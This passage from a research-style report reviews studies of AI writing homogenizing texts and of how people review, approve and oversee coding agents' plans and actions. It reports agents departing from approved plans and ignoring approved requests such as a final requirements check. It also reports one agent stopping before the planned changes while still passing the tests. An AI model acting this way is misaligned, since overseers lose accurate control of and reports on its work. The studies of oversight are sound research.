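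### Indian and American writers

AI can also make groups of people write more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 people in India and 58 in the United States each wrote in English about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, then an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random subset received autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, so the AI suggested content but no structure.

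In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The Indian texts moved toward the Americans' natural style more than the American texts moved toward the Indians'. A program trained to identify the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The increase in similarity is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the researchers treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 118 people.

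The descriptions seem to have changed more than the choices. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned the goddess Laxmi and the worship of cows, while those with AI wrote more generally about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The assistant always suggested Christmas first, but 5 of the 36 Indians with AI chose it, a similar share to the 3 of 24 without. With AI, 44% picked an Indian public figure, compared with 54% without, but the groups were too small to tell whether AI caused that gap.

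### Fewer arguments and plots

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured what people argued, which neither earlier study did. It covered 195 debates in the *New York Times*, each with several invited writers. The researchers had five AI models answer the same questions, then used another model to extract and compare the arguments and to label each paragraph's function. In the table, an argument is unique if no other essay in an equal-sized sample from the same debate and group contains substantially the same one.

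| Measure | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments that are unique | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Supporting reasons that are unique, among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting paragraphs followed directly by a proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% |

In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced the same advice, which was to keep up basic hygiene and drop the rest. Two of the nine human writers agreed. Others wrote about religious purification, advertising or cultural differences.

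When Kim and colleagues asked the models for varied answers, between 45% and 82% of the models' main arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. The structure barely changed, although the researchers had also asked for variety in how the essays developed. The models still tended to open with a claim, support it and end with a proposal. A user who asks an AI for several outlines may get different topics arranged in much the same way.

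The gap is probably smaller at work. Editors who invite several writers to a debate have reason to choose people who disagree, whereas colleagues in one office may think alike even without AI. The study also used unedited AI essays, so it shows what models propose without measuring how much of it people would accept.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories from an online forum, using human and automatic judgments of narrative similarity. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Telling models what to avoid, or raising the randomness of their output, did not solve the problem.

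### When texts do not converge

AI help doesn't always make texts more alike, as the four-day-week essays showed. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people for metaphors about experiences such as a boring class. People who received five AI metaphors, each with an explanation, produced metaphors that were more alike than those of people working alone. People who wrote their own metaphor and received AI suggestions only for the explanation produced metaphors about as varied as the unaided ones. But when Dong and Yakura measured the metaphor and explanation together, that group's texts were also more alike than unaided ones.

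In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. The texts people wrote from AI ideas kept most or all of their variety. In one test, participants proposed hypotheses to explain odd observations, such as stars disappearing one by one. Three judges then took samples of 20 answers and grouped those that expressed the same hypothesis.

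| Source of the answers | Average number of distinct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
| One AI model alone | 1.8 |
| Ten AI models playing varied characters, alone | 7.2 |
| People using one model's ideas | 7.7 |
| People using ideas from the ten models | 8.5 |

The difference probably comes from how much the AI wrote. The metaphor writers received finished metaphors that they could submit with little change. Nguyen and colleagues gave people phrases of three to five words, and turning "dark matter sheet" into a hypothesis takes some thought. In both experiments, the parts that AI had written out in full became more alike. A bare heading is closer to the short phrases, which suggests that headings alone might reduce the variety of people's texts less than full drafts do. The evidence for this is thin, since the judges saw only two tasks and a one-sentence hypothesis has little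 structure to compare.

Using several assistants may also help. In an essay experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people who wrote with two assistants in different roles kept a wider range of ideas than people who wrote with one. In the camera pitches, AI users who earned bonuses for originality wrote more varied texts than those who earned them for quality, though still less varied than people working alone.

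The prompt can determine whether AI makes texts more similar or more varied. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), an AI model rewrote 1,375 student essays under three different prompts, and another model scored each version from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Asking the AI simply to improve the essay cut the variance in depth of argument by 47%. Asking it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and link the paragraphs better raised that variance by 89%. However, the variance in how well the paragraphs connected fell by 68% to 78% under all three prompts, mostly because the AI repaired badly connected essays.

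A teacher might welcome equal scores. Equal scores don't mean equal content, since two essays can both score 4 for cohesion while arguing opposite sides. The students had no part in the rewriting, so the result shows how a prompt changes a text, not how students respond to it.

### Similar texts and changed conclusions

When researchers assign AI access at random and the texts written with it are more alike, AI must have changed what some people wrote. This does not show that anyone reached a conclusion they would otherwise have rejected, because a hundred managers could use the same headings and stock phrases and still each recommend what they would have recommended alone.

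An AI outline can also change people's decisions without making them more similar. Suppose 70 of 100 managers would recommend repairing the software and 30 would recommend buying a new product, and an AI outline reverses those numbers. The chance that two randomly chosen managers agree is about 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 in both cases, so a similarity measure would show no change, even though the outline lowered the share recommending repair by 40 percentage points. An assistant that gives each user a different outline could likewise influence all of them without making their memos more similar.

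### Panels of independent reviewers

Similarity matters in its own right to institutions that ask several people for separate opinions, such as journals, grant panels and procurement committees. They do so partly because one reviewer may notice what another misses. If three reviewers each overlook a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it in 2.7% of cases (0.3³).

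Now suppose all three reviewers start from outlines by the same AI. In 20% of cases, the outline leaves out the relevant question and all three miss the flaw. In the other 80%, each reviewer independently misses the flaw 12.5% of the time. Each still misses 30% of flaws (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but all three now miss the same flaw in about 20% of cases. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem, since none has become less accurate. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments above measured errors on review panels.

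A shared list of questions can still be a useful reminder, so a panel could keep it but have some members write down their own questions first.

Giving reviewers different AI models is a weaker safeguard. In the newspaper debates, when asked for variety, all five models together found 98.1% of the arguments that several people made but only 67.8% of those that a single person made. Dong and Yakura also doubt that spreading users across providers restores independence, because different models tend to give similar answers.

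AI may filter out unusual points again when someone uses it to rank or summarize the reviews. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators on human essays from the debates. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, though for one evaluator the tendency could have been due to chance. Common arguments may sometimes be better, and the study did not test whether they were. But a chair who reads only an AI's ranking could miss an objection that just one reviewer raised.

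## Experiments on reviewing and editing AI agents' plans

An agent's plan is easiest to correct before the agent acts on it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly by measuring whether they catch mistakes. The experiments give some idea of which edits people make and how well they can judge a plan by reading it, though none was designed to measure framing power.

### How plan mode works

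Suppose a developer wants a bookmark manager to move deleted bookmarks to a trash folder instead of erasing them. In a coding tool with a plan mode, the work goes through six stages, as Felder, Cena and Chen explain in *WAYPOINT* (2026).

1. The developer makes a request, often by pasting in a ticket that describes the feature.
2. The agent explores the code. It reads the files that handle deletion and looks for other features that depend on them. In Claude Code, Anthropic allows only read-only tools at this stage, so the agent can't edit any source files.
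3. The agent drafts a plan that lists the files it will change and how. It might mark bookmarks as deleted in the database, hide them from search and add a trash page.
4. The developer reviews the plan and can question it, ask for changes or, in some tools, rewrite it.
5. The developer approves the plan, which gives the agent permission to change the code.
6. The agent executes the plan.

The agent may also ask clarifying questions before it writes the plan, as the data company Snowflake explains in *Agent mode and Plan mode*.

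Unlike the voters in the setter model, the developer can change the proposal. But the agent may not follow the plan the developer approves. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents often departed from their plans. The analysis also found that good plans helped agents fix software problems, but that agents did worse with a poor plan than with none.

### Plans for everyday tasks

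In the largest experiment on editing plans, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday, non-coding tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions during execution, some could do both and some could do neither. The agent worked in a simulation and ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model.

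People who could edit the plan could reword steps (content edits) and could also add, delete or split them (usually structural edits). Three of the six plans were sound, and the other three had flaws that required a structural edit.

In the currency task, the customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into one main step, but the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The user had to split the step in two. The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number from its last five digits. The plan for a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the agent's available actions.

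The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked people whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Calibrated trust is the share of people who trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one.

| Task | Edit needed | Quality without editing | Quality in the two groups that could edit | Calibrated trust across the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Split a step | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
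| Credit card payment | Add a step | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Television repair | Delete a step | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Of the 121 people who were allowed to edit plans, 104 did so at least once. Their edits improved only the currency plan, and the agent still completed both transactions in that task for only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit, compared with nobody in the groups that couldn't. Editing made the sound plans worse, and average quality across all six tasks fell from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7. People who could edit also reported more mental effort, more frustration and less confidence in the plans.

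Someone who trusted every plan would get a trust score of 0 on each of the three flawed plans and 1 on each of the three sound ones, for an average of 0.5. All four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51, so participants as a whole were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones than someone who approved every plan without reading it. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

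There are two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. First, the flaw in the currency plan broke a formatting rule that participants had learned in a short tutorial. The plan looked complete to anyone who forgot the rule, because it mentioned both transactions. Second, the researchers scored trust against their own rating of the plan, rather than what the agent then did. Among people who could not intervene at all, the agent got the right result for 78% with the flawed credit card plan, but for only 6% with the sound Japan plan, because it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about the outcome, but the researchers counted their trust as misplaced.

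People deleted 394 steps, added 183 and split 126, which is almost one such change per plan. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that people edit content before structure, because the interface had a button for each of these changes and He and colleagues don't report how often people reworded a step. The plans also had up to three levels of detail, and deleting a minor sub-step such as "confirm successful login" barely changes a plan's structure. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed. People were willing to remove and rearrange steps when the tool made it easy, but few made the one change that a flawed plan needed.

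The experiment doesn't show how a plan's framing affects people's decisions, because everyone who worked on a given task had the same plan and the same fixed goal. For example, both currency transactions exchanged dollars for euros, so a bank clerk might have asked whether the customer would prefer a single larger purchase. The agent's plan didn't include this question, and the researchers' answer key required two transactions. To measure the effect of framing, the researchers could have given half of the participants a plan that began with the clerk's question and compared what the two groups decided to buy.

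Some mistakes were easier to correct once the agent had started work. When the task was planning a trip to Japan, 22% to 23% of people who could step in during execution got a correct result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. A reviewer can find little to object to in a step called "select an itinerary", but can notice wrong dates in an actual itinerary. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports a similar benefit in an experiment with 16 people, where taking part in each of the agent's decisions affected both the results and how well people understood the task. Other tools let people return to the plan after work has begun. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which researchers and an agent share a plan inside a document and alternate between changing it and carrying it out.

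### Feeling in control

Letting people change a plan may make them trust it more without making it better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, explored this in a preliminary study in which 30 people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. In one part, people could choose one of two steps, and the model would rewrite the rest of the plan from that step.

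When people could ask for a revised plan, their trust in the planner averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 when they could not. They also judged slightly fewer plans correctly, 1.38 out of 2 compared with 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only a hint that people may check plans less carefully once they have asked for a revision. The same model wrote the revised plan, which was not guaranteed to be correct.

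Explanations significantly raised the number of correct judgments, to 1.76 out of 2. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and people could read in each one whether the plan was right or wrong before they decided. In practice, overseers rarely get such a reliable verdict, especially from the agent that wrote the plan.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people check an AI's work better when they can edit its breakdown of a task. Eighteen experienced Python users analysed data with three tools, all based on GPT-4 Turbo. One was an ordinary chatbot. Another, Stepwise, worked through the task one step at a time and let people edit its assumptions at each step. The third, Phasewise, listed its assumptions about the whole task, then gave a plan and finally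 wrote the code. People could edit all three.

The researchers chose six tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. When it looked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, for example, it overlooked some of the company's sub-brands. With the two editable tools, participants felt more in control and found it easier to correct the AI. One said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

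However, their results were not reliably better. The tools did not differ significantly in how long people took or how many hints they needed (13 with the chatbot, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise). In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they had finished while the analysis still contained an error, so feeling in control was clearly a poor guide to how much checking remained. With 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

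The two editable tools also discouraged some structural edits. If someone changed an early part, the AI regenerated everything after it and discarded any edits to those later parts. One participant avoided going back to the beginning because "everything underneath it will drop". Several participants also noticed that Stepwise didn't show what was coming next. It is hard to notice that a breakdown is missing a part when you see only one part at a time.

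More recent work has found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked records of what a computer-using agent had done, rather than its plans. An interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

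### How practitioners review plans

These experiments took place in laboratories or online, where participants had little at stake. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners to learn how people review plans at work. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand.

The practitioners often had a sensible reason. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then checked the code line by line. Others accepted plans because they could easily undo the work. This saves time when a plan's mistakes show up in the code, but one practitioner skipped a section that would have saved half an hour during deployment. Another had been asked for confirmation so often that they approved by reflex ("Enter, Enter, Enter") and no longer discussed the plan with the agent. Checking code line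 by line is also a poor way to notice a feature that the plan left out, because no line of code represents it.

Careful reading also can't reveal a problem caused by a constraint the reviewer doesn't know about. The practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, not whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems, but a network restriction made that connection impossible. The restriction was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". By the definition used for the invoicing memo, these are cases of missing information, not framing power, although the reviewer may find the two hard to tell apart.

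A plan can also affect what people check later. One practitioner barely reviewed the finished code because they had already read the plan and used it to choose which parts to inspect. If the plan had left out an important part, they could easily have missed it in the code too.

### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that has the agent write its plan in a fixed format. The plan lists the code and documents the agent examined and those it couldn't reach. It also lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, and its main decisions with the alternatives it rejected. Each phase ends with criteria for completion. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion. To avoid repeated confirmations, the tool treats any assumption or decision the developer doesn't reject as accepted.

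Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and the researchers varied the order. The two features were a trash folder and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand, for an open-source bookmark manager that none of the developers knew. The developers stopped once they had accepted a plan, and agents later carried out all 32 plans without human help.

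The developers made 83 separate requests or comments with Waypoint and 54 with the ordinary plan modes.

| What the developer did | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Asked for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Corrected or added something the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Asked for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Approved a particular part | 8 | 0 |
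| Asked for a change to the plan's structure or form | 7 | 12 |
| Specified how to build something | 6 | 7 |
| Directed the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |

Waypoint seems to have directed developers' attention toward what the software should do and how to check it. But review and revision also took longer, averaging 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, including the agent's own revision time, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary plan modes. Developers made one request every 3.5 minutes with Waypoint and one every 2.4 minutes without it, so some of the additional requests may come from the additional time. Review was still uneven, and in 7 of the 32 sessions the developer made no requests or comments.

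Developers reported more control with Waypoint (4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.25) and felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes, but they did not do significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. With three questions and 16 people, the quiz could have missed a real improvement. If there was no improvement, Waypoint made people more willing to approve plans without helping them understand those plans better.

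The developers rarely edited a plan themselves. In Waypoint, they made only two direct edits and left 56 comments for the agent to act on. Felder and colleagues sorted the developers' requests by purpose, which makes structural edits hard to count. Their category "structure or form" covers how the plan is presented, while a request for new behaviour can add a whole new part to the work. Two requests changed the structure of the work but had nothing to do with how the plan looked. One developer asked for a final stage that would compare the finished software with every requirement, and another asked the agent to route changes through one shared module instead of altering 83 places separately.

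### From the accepted plan to the code

Felder and colleagues checked whether agents followed 51 requests about behaviour, building methods or tests that had been included in accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 such requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the others. One ignored request was for the final comparison with every requirement, which the agent had included in its plan and the developer had approved.

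Better review explains only part of the difference. Waypoint also told agents to test their work against the plan's criteria and record the evidence, and six of the seven requests that agents ignored without Waypoint concerned tests, final checks or working in small increments. The additional work raised the average implementation time from 15.0 to 21.7 minutes and the average cost from $3.29 to $4.15.

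It is also unclear whether the longer reviews led to better software. All 32 implementations passed every test of the behaviour the tickets required, as did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. The tests were too easy to separate good plans from bad ones. One implementation passed them all even though the agent had stopped before making the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

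The experiment provides even less evidence about framing power, because the tickets already specified what to build, which was the most important question. The ticket for the trash folder began with the problem that people might delete bookmarks by accident, but then specified a trash folder as the solution. A developer who thought automatic backups would be better therefore had no reason to propose them. Waypoint also changed the plan's format at the same time as the way the agent wrote it and the tools for reviewing it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of structure.

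### Choosing between two plans

If a plan leaves something out, an overseer can ask for another and choose between them, but this helps only if people can tell which plan is better. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) tested that ability with 126 people and 300 questions. Some questions were arithmetic problems, and the rest were trivia that took several searches to answer. Language models wrote two plans for each question.

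Participants saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them more. The researchers then gave them one of the two at random and recorded whether they answered correctly and how fast. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the arithmetic questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, hardly better than chance. Individual participants also generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked.

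People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia questions, plans that repeated words from the question. Neither feature reliably made a plan more helpful, though shorter plans did help with trivia. Some problems appeared only when people tried to follow the steps. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned "major films". Several people who followed the preferred plan searched for "biggest box office hit" and landed on the wrong page.

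Having an AI model choose the plan would not have helped much. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the more helpful plan for 58.7% of the arithmetic questions and 56.3% of the trivia questions. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to predict where a person will have trouble.

Because the researchers assigned the plans at random, their results also contain something close to a measurement of framing power. One question concerned a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots in each game. People had to work out how many three-point shots the player made per game. One plan used totals for the season and divided by the number of games at the end. The other divided first:

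345 / 15 = 23 points per game

23 − 4 − (5 × 2) = 9 points from three-point shots

9 / 3 = 3 shots

Most people preferred the plan with season totals, but only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer on their first try, compared with everyone who followed the per-game plan. The information was the same and the plans differed mainly in the order of their steps, so structure alone may explain the gap of 70 percentage points.

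Balepur and colleagues chose this extreme case to illustrate how preferences can go wrong, and an average of only about seven people followed each plan. The plans also differed in wording, and people could not edit them, although they could skip a question or write their own plan. Balepur and colleagues found that most failures on the least helpful plans happened because people carried out a valid step badly, so the effect probably had little to do with which options people considered. Dividing at the end means working with larger numbers, which leaves more room for mistakes. A plan's structure can therefore change a conclusion by making the work harder, even if it doesn't hide any options.

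### Edits and rival plans

These experiments varied different things, and only one of them gave people a complete rival plan.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Edits people could make | Rival plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Permission to edit the plan or correct the agent's actions | Content and structural | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Correctness, explanations and the option of a revision | None directly; people chose where the AI should start rewriting | Only a revised version of the same plan |
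| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | How the tool divided the task and what people could edit | Content and structural, except in the chatbot | None; each person saw one breakdown per task |
| Felder and colleagues | The plan's format and the tools for reviewing it | Content and structural, mostly by asking the agent | Only alternatives the agent had rejected |
| Balepur and colleagues | Which of two plans people followed | None, but people could write their own plan | Yes |

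In the one experiment with a full rival plan, people could not edit what they received, so it is still unknown whether seeing a second plan would prompt people to restructure the first. The arithmetic and trivia results suggest that they would often choose the wrong plan, but a rival plan could also help them clarify what they want. A developer who sees a plan for automatic backups next to one for a trash folder may realize that the real aim is to protect bookmarks, even if they can't predict which plan will work better.

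The rejected alternatives in Waypoint may have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a plan mentions that the agent considered moving deleted bookmarks to a separate table, the developer can reopen that decision with one comment. But the agent chose which alternatives to list, and it listed them for individual decisions, not for the plan as a whole.

Researchers could test the effect of rival plans by asking developers to address accidental deletion, without suggesting a solution in the request. Some developers would receive a plan for a trash folder, others a plan for backups, and a third group both. Everyone could edit or discard what they received. If most developers in the first two groups approved whichever solution they saw, the plans would be considerably influencing how developers framed the problem. The third group would show which solution developers prefer when they see both.

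## Surveys and usage records of plan approval at work

A developer who works with a coding agent makes three separate decisions. In the bookmark manager example, the developer decides whether to approve the plan for a trash folder, whether to allow a command that changes the database during the work, and whether to accept the finished code. Surveys and usage records cover all three decisions, and people are much more careful with some than with others. But none of these sources compares people who received different plans for the same task, so they can't measure framing power directly.

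### Plan approval at Atlassian

Some of the most detailed records of plan approval come from the software company Atlassian. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a tool based on GPT-4 that Atlassian's engineers used between July and September 2024. An engineer chose an issue (a written request for a feature or a fix), and HULA listed the relevant files and wrote a plan for changing each one. The engineer could edit the list and the plan, or give HULA further instructions for a new plan. After the engineer approved the plan, HULA wrote the code. The engineer could then open a pull request, which colleagues review before the change becomes part of the product.

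| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Engineers merged the pull request | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of HULA's plans, but only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. Approval committed them to little, since it only told HULA to start writing code. Some engineers may have approved a doubtful plan to see what the code would look like. They went no further with 281 of the 376 issues for which HULA wrote code, so much of the checking may have happened after they saw the code. Engineers could also copy the code and finish it by hand, and these figures may not fully count those cases.

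A high approval rate is what one would expect if the plans were good, but also if the reviews were weak. Let *g* be the share of plans that are good, *a* the share of good plans that reviewers approve, and *b* the share of bad plans that they approve. Then

approval rate = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*

Reviewers who never make a mistake would approve 82% of plans if 82% were good. The approval rate would also be 82% if only 40% were good and reviewers approved all of those and 70% of the bad ones (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82). Telling these cases apart requires grading the plans independently, which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not do for the plans that engineers approved.

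A survey covered 109 people who had used HULA to generate code at least once. Only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have approached it. These answers describe HULA in general, so they don't show that engineers approved plans they thought were wrong. The survey also left out anyone who had given up before HULA wrote any code, and those people may have thought less of its plans.

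A separate test better shows what the plans might have left out. Without human help, HULA planned 369 issues that Atlassian's engineers had already resolved. On average, it found 30% of the files the engineers had changed, and it listed exactly the right files for 15% of the issues. In the survey, 71% of people agreed that the files HULA listed were relevant, but a list can contain only relevant files and still omit others that are needed. Fewer people, 62%, said the files matched how they would have approached the issue, which is closer to judging whether the list was complete. Engineers could add missing files and choose issues that suited the tool, so the 30% figure may not apply to the plans they approved.

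The records don't show how many plans engineers edited before approving them, or whether the edits changed content or structure. Like the tickets for the bookmark manager, the issue had set the goal in advance, so even a complete record of edits would mostly be about how to do the work.

### Plan rejections in Claude Code

More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. This is good evidence that users treat the two decisions differently, and that the practitioners who described approving plans by reflex are not typical of all users.

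HULA's approval rate counts issues, whereas Anthropic's figure seems to count each plan that a user sees, so comparing the two doesn't show that Claude Code users are stricter than Atlassian's engineers. If Claude presented 100 plans, including revisions, and users rejected 39 but eventually accepted a plan for every task, the 100 plans would belong to 61 tasks. Counted by task, as HULA counts issues, the approval rate would be 100%.

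Anthropic doesn't define a rejection or report what users objected to. A developer who wants a different file name and one who thinks the whole feature is a mistake might both count as rejecting the plan. To learn about framing, one would need to know how often the revised plan had different parts, rather than the same parts with different details.

Some developers get a second plan without rejecting the first. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who had several agents write or review plans and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions. One developer asked two models to plan from similar prompts, had each borrow good ideas from the other's plan, and then had the model that had done better merge the two plans. Most laboratory experiments lack rival plans like these. But merging the plans removes some of the benefit of having two, because a developer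 who reads only the merged plan can't see where the originals differed.

### Approval of single actions

An agent may ask for permission to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service while it works. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they handle these requests and review code. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing that someone reviews code carefully therefore does little to predict how carefully they approve actions.

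The 61% figure may make the problem sound worse than it is, because it includes every developer who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was highest for access to the internet and other outside services (36%) and lowest for passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that quick approval can also be sensible when an action is familiar or low-risk.

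Only 34% of developers gave their agents a high degree of autonomy in planning, the lowest share among 11 activities, compared with 53% for testing. For all seven types of action, developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning also more often approved the action without close review. People who leave the plan to the agent therefore don't seem to compensate by checking its actions more closely.

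The most common reason developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working, selected by 65%, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Risky or destructive commands were selected by 34%. Developers evidently care about what the agent is trying to achieve, but a misunderstanding is easiest to spot when the result looks odd. A trash folder, for example, looks like a reasonable response to accidental deletion even if backups would have been better.

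All of these answers are self-reports from people who currently use agents, so they leave out anyone who has stopped. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out incomplete and suspicious ones. Because they surveyed everyone only once, they can't tell whether granting autonomy leads people to check less or whether some people trust agents more in every respect.

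### Automatic approval and interruptions

Usage records don't rely on people's memory of their own habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

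Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident or skilled from the start, or they may attempt harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt.

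People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate. They suggest that people mostly interrupt to improve how the agent does a task and rarely to change the task, although a correction can sometimes do both.

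The agent also stops on its own, and in 35% of those stops it offered the user a choice between approaches. In these cases the agent sets the agenda. The records don't include how often users chose something that wasn't on the list. That figure would be better evidence of framing effects than any approval rate, particularly if the researchers also varied which approaches the agent offered.

People will probably make fewer decisions about an agent's individual actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checks the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. Even before then, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The checks aim to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. They would not stop an agent from safely building the wrong feature, so users' main chances to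 notice that mistake are when they review the plan and the finished work.

### Acceptance of finished work

Reviewing finished code takes much more effort than approving an action, and many developers can't keep up. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who said a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived.

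Reviewers may also become less demanding with time. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that people who repeatedly see pull requests from agents approve more of them and write fewer comments on individual lines. As with HULA's plans, the work could have improved, or reviewers could be paying less attention.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning together with it, monitoring it while it worked and reviewing the results. According to Felder and colleagues' summary of the interviews, some developers treated the plan as a stand-in for the work. They assumed that the agent would follow the plan, so they spent less effort on reviewing the code.

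According to the same summary, the developers rarely monitored agents in practice, whereas 57% of respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The two groups may have worked differently, or survey respondents may overstate how much they watch. All 17 interviewees were experienced users of agents, and 12 of them worked for Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The interviews can therefore show that some capable developers use plans as stand-ins, but not how common this is or how many mistakes it lets through.

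### Whether agents follow approved plans

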